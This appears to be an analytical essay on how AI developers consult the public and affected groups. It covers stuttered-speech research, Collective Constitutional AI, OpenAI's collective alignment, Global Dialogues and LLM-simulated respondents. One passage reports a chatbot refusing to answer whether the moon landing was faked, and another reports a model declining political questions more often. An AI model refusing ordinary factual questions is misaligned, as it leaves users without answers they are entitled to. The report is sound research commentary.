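Therapists know a great deal about people who stutter, but the two groups differ in the transcripts they prefer. Therapists mostly prefer verbatim ones, so a developer who had let them answer for their clients could easily have chosen the wrong default. Therapists also had a large role in the survey that revealed this difference. According to *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, two of them drafted the first questions for both groups, recommended the languages and helped to distribute the survey. Concerns that therapists don't usually hear about were therefore less likely to get into the questionnaire.

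Spokespersons, such as therapists speaking for their clients, are better at suggesting what to ask and whom the researchers have missed than at estimating how many people want something. Researchers could easily check these estimates by asking ten therapists, before a survey, to predict what share of their clients would choose each transcript style, and then comparing the predictions with the results. Therapists who predicted well for the clients the survey reached would deserve more trust about the clients it missed, though not complete trust, because they may know those clients less well.

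For some people with global aphasia, a relative or clinician may be the only practical source of judgments about an output. Researchers should then record who gave each answer, and check it with the person with aphasia whenever nodding or pointing is enough to answer the question.

### Large consultations about chatbots

Some developers have tried to reach far more people than the speech studies did. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs a series of online discussions about AI, called Global Dialogues, and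 reviews them in *Democracy and AI* (2025).

| Exercise | Who took part | Who was missing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | People unfamiliar with generative AI | The principles and some answers of an experimental model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | People who can't read English | Parts of the Model Spec |
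| Global Dialogues in 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | People outside online panels | Partners' plans for testing models, according to the organiser |

Collective Constitutional AI used a sample that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company's tools didn't let the researchers track race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They judged the filter harmless because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but that leaves 42% who had not. If only the 58% could have passed the screening, a principle that 90% of participants supported would have the support of between 52% and 94% of all adults. The most popular principles would therefore have a majority even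 if everyone screened out opposed them, but one with 80% support might not.

Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. They submitted 1,127, and moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that training principles couldn't meet. A program then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and multiplied the share who agreed in each:

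consensus score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little harsh because multiplying the shares lets either group block a statement it strongly opposes. But this protects only minorities large enough to form one of the two groups. A sample of 1,002 would contain about ten people who stutter. If all ten were in a group of 500 and voted against a statement that 95% of the others supported, agreement in that group would fall only to 93%.

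The researchers trained two models in the same way, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public put more weight on impartiality and asked for a chatbot that was accessible and flexible for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness.

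The two models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the scientific evidence, while the other refused to answer. On political questions, however, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. Its answers were therefore 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, even though a broad sample of Americans had written its principles. People may want a chatbot to stay neutral on political questions when they have opinions themselves.

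Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated this for any single principle. The request for accessibility also shows the limits of a general sample. People without a disability can agree that a chatbot should be accessible, but their agreement doesn't settle whether it should keep somebody's repeated words.

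In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had already mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. For the 2025 exercise, each participant ranked four possible replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the ranking. Participants could write their explanations in their own language but had to read English, so the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot should talk in Hindi or Swahili. A third of the participants came from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

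OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret, in part because chance alone would give 50% if it counts pairs of replies. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had also learned from human preferences earlier in training, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

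Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI documents a change to its written rules, which is more than most consultations achieve, but it doesn't measure whether its models behaved differently afterwards. The change applied to a single set of defaults for everybody, and OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy people who disagree about values.

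Global Dialogues recruits participants through Prolific for online discussions lasting 15 to 60 minutes, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page. Prolific explains in a case study that a sample of 1,000 matches each region's share of the world's population. But where people were hard to find, anybody in the region could join, first come, first served, so one well-connected country could fill most of its neighbours' places. A sample of 1,000 from 70 countries averages about 14 people per country, far too few to show what people in any one country think.

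The larger gap is between people on online panels and everybody else. *Towards the study of world misinformation* (2025) warns that platforms such as Prolific draw on "narrow and digitally literate demographics". Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, writes that more than one in ten people "across the planet" use AI for emotional support every day. Many of the people whom panels miss can be counted as non-users, since somebody without internet access can hardly use a chatbot daily. If a quarter of the world's people are offline, 10% of those online is 7.5% of everybody. Survey results about opinions are harder to correct than those about behaviour, because people who have never used a chatbot may still have views about it.

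The way organisers ask a question can matter as much as whom they ask. Agnew reports that 37% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, while *Democracy and AI* reports 58% for a similar statement about local elected representatives. The statements weren't identical and the figures may come from different rounds, but the 21-point gap is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

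The Collective Intelligence Project says the organisations that used the results include Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes. It also says that tests built with Weval, its platform for turning public priorities into chatbot evaluations, influenced how laboratories tuned their models, but it doesn't identify a particular model or a change in its behaviour. More concretely, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias, with over 70% agreement across the groups. Anyone can apply such a rubric to a new model and compare the scores.

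### Simulated respondents

Researchers can have a large language model generate survey answers in the role of a 70-year-old farmer or a person with aphasia, at almost no cost. If the answers were accurate, researchers could use them to fill in the views of people they had missed.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give little support so far for using models as stand-ins for missing people. GPT-5.1 predicted participants' favourite transcript style in only half of SpeechSpectrum's tasks. Samiksha offers a looser comparison, in which LLM judges agreed only weakly with human raters. In both studies, the models' answers also varied much less than people's. This is a serious fault in a stand-in, because it can hide the minority preferences that a consultation is supposed to find.

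The Collective Intelligence Project is developing a broader test. Agnew describes comparing language models' predictions with the Global Dialogues answers of particular groups to find out which communities the models misrepresent, but she gives no accuracy figures. The comparison should catch models that rely on stereotypes about a country or an age group. However, its "ground truth" comes from an online panel, so a model could predict the answers of people on Prolific perfectly and still be wrong about people in the same communities who are offline.

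A simulation of unreached people is hard to check, because checking it requires real answers from them. Researchers can run a partial test by withholding the answers of a group they did reach. For example, they could give a model only the answers of dialect speakers under 60, have it predict the answers of older speakers, and compare its predictions with what those speakers actually said. Accurate predictions would show that the model can extend its predictions to a new age group, but only among people who answer online surveys.

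Errors in the simulation also carry over into the final result. If 70% of a community is unreached and the model is wrong about them by 20 points, the estimate for the whole community is off by 14 points. Ignoring the unreached would produce the same error if 80% of the people reached wanted clean text but only 60% of the unreached did. Researchers can more safely use a simulation to find confusing questions before they spend money on field interviews, and then ask the people themselves.
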